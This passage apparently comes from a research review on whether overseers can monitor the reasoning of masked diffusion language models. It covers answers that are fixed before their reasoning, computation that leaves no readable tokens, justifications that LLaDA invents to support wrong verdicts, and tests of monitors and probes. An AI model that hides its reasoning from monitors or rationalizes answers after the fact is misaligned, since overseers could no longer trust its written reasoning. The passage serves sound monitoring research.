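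A sampler that can fill positions in any order may still finish the answer late. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked LLaDA to print its answer before its reasoning on arithmetic problems of four difficulty levels, using 256 sampling steps. The sampler finished the answer at about step 10 for the easiest problems and step 203 for the hardest, because it fills in confident predictions first and LLaDA was less confident about the answers to harder problems. Across three benchmarks, printing the answer first lowered LLaDA's accuracy by at most a relative 14%, compared with up to 67% for the left-to-right Qwen2.5.

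Waiting wasn't enough on the hardest level, where only one answer was correct. Difficulty doesn't reliably predict whether an answer came before its reasoning, so anyone who wants to know has to check the log. MATH-500 is harder than GSM8K, but far more of LLaDA's responses were answer-first on MATH-500, where it solved only 27.5% of the problems with 512 tokens.

### Serial and parallel computation

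Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, prove which problems an idealised masked diffusion model can solve in a given number of steps. In their model, one transformer chooses the positions and another fills them, and they allow it to replace earlier tokens. For an input of length N and enough output space, they show that:

- With a fixed number of steps, however long the input, the model can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class for which circuits of constant depth and moderate size suffice.
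- With about log N steps, it can recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. Under a standard conjecture, a chain of thought with about log N tokens can't do this.
- Problems that probably require sequential work, such as computing the output of an arbitrary Boolean circuit, don't get the same benefit from parallel steps.

The first result supports the argument for monitoring, because a computation too deep for a few runs has to pass through written tokens. The second shows how short the record can be. To check whether a string of 1,000 bits has an odd number of ones, a left-to-right model might write 1,000 running results, one after another. A parallel method can combine the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and finish in about ten rounds. The log contains all the intermediate results, but they form a tree rather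 than an argument that someone can read from start to finish.

Such tokens are not guaranteed to be readable. In part of the proof, a masked diffusion model imitates a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. It does this by copying the transformer's internal vectors into its output, using one token for each vector entry. A reader could not make sense of these tokens even with a complete log. This is a mathematical construction that nobody has observed in a trained model, and Sheffield and colleagues' standard excludes models trained to encode internal states this way.

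Any-order training aims for a model that has learned every conditional exactly. Svete and Sabharwal prove that such a model can't compute anything beyond AC⁰ if it fills positions in random order. The order will sometimes put the answer first, so one run of the network must be able to produce it from the question alone. A perfect any-order model would therefore never need its written reasoning. Real networks fall short of this ideal on hard problems, so the reasoning can help if the sampler postpones uncertain answers.

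The theorems describe what a model with suitable weights could compute, but training may not find those weights. Svete and Sabharwal suspect that the rule their constructions use to choose positions would be difficult for transformers to learn.

### Readable and faithful reasoning

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning on legibility and coverage, which mean roughly whether a reader can follow it and whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. "12 plus 5 gives 17" does well on both, whichever log it comes from.

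Faithfulness also requires that the written reasoning led to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning rather than bypassing it. In plain masked diffusion without remasking, the log can show that a token didn't affect the answer because it was filled afterward, but it can't show that a token filled earlier did.

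In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave LLaDA 8B a claim with evidence and had it produce a one-word verdict and a short justification. Even when the prompt asked for the justification first, LLaDA settled the verdict within the first few steps.

Devasier then set the verdict to an incorrect one and had LLaDA write the justification around it. In 56% of cases the justification supported the wrong verdict, mostly with faulty logic or invented facts. In the other 44% it contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. Another language model classified the justifications, so the exact split is uncertain.

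In the reverse test, Devasier supplied a justification and had LLaDA fill in only the verdict. Accuracy was 97.1% with justifications written by people and 57.3% with those LLaDA had written for incorrect verdicts, which shows that the verdict depends strongly on a justification that is already visible. In ordinary generation, however, LLaDA fills in the verdict first, so the justification it writes afterward can't have produced that verdict.

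Accuracy fell from 86.2% with no delay to 71.9% when the sampler had to write 90% of the justification before giving its verdict. Devasier's separate scores for true and false claims imply that about 71% of the claims were false, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored nearly as well as the sampler did with this delay.

In mathematics, by contrast, Yeom and colleagues found that delaying the answer improved accuracy. They held back the answer slot in their multiple-choice task until about halfway through generation, and in a control condition held back one reasoning token instead. Accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher than in the control for LLaDA 8B and 13.9 points higher for Dream. The results probably differ from Devasier's because arithmetic needs intermediate results, while Devasier's prompts already contained the evidence. Forcing the answer to come last makes the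 text chronological, but it can also make the answers worse.

### When more than tokens passes between steps

In DiffusionGemma, which isn't a plain masked diffusion model, the bottleneck includes more than tokens. It also includes a self-conditioning signal, which is a vector for each position that averages token embeddings weighted by their predicted probabilities. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) reports that the upper bound on the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the left-to-right Gemma 4 model it came from if these intermediate states don't count as interpretable, and 1.1 times if they do. The higher figure assumes 48 steps per block, but the model usually takes 12 to 16.

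To find out how much the vectors matter, Engels and colleagues kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 0.03. Neither restriction lowered performance on their benchmarks. Even at the first step, more than 85% of the tokens above 0.03 matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one. These results support the lower figure. But Sheffield and colleagues' standard excludes blends of token embeddings, which would include a blend of only eight, so the higher figure seems to apply under their rules.

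Anyone who reads only the final text also misses tokens that the model wrote and later replaced. Engels and colleagues had DiffusionGemma continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In successful runs, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to compute later terms, and then replaced it. A plain masked diffusion model can do this only if its sampler remasks tokens, in which case the log has to include the removed tokens.

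### Tests of monitors

The same study provides the most direct test of monitoring so far. Engels and colleagues ran an existing set of evaluations on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. Some change the prompt in a controlled way and check whether a monitor can infer from the response how the change affected the model's reasoning. Others check whether the monitor can find evidence of a step that every correct solution needs. The two models were about equally easy to monitor.

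The result may not hold for reasoning inside a single block. DiffusionGemma's responses covered many blocks, so the model wrote them mostly in reading order from one block to the next. Engels and colleagues didn't test responses that fit in one block. They also list as an open question how often the model writes an answer first and then reasoning to justify it.

*D²-Monitor* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal vectors instead of its written reasoning. It trains linear probes on these vectors across denoising steps to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The probes could catch a harmful request that the output doesn't reveal, but they don't test whether the model's reasoning is faithful.

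No one appears to have published a test of whether an unmasking log helps a monitor of a plain masked diffusion model. One could run LLaDA on questions with and without a hint in the prompt and select those where the hint changes the answer. One monitor would receive the finished text, another the text with its log, and a third the text with the log's step numbers shuffled. If the monitor with the real log detected the hint's influence better than the other two, that would suggest the unmasking order is useful for monitoring. Repeating the test with blocks of 32 tokens would show whether the log still helps when the model writes in nearly reading order.
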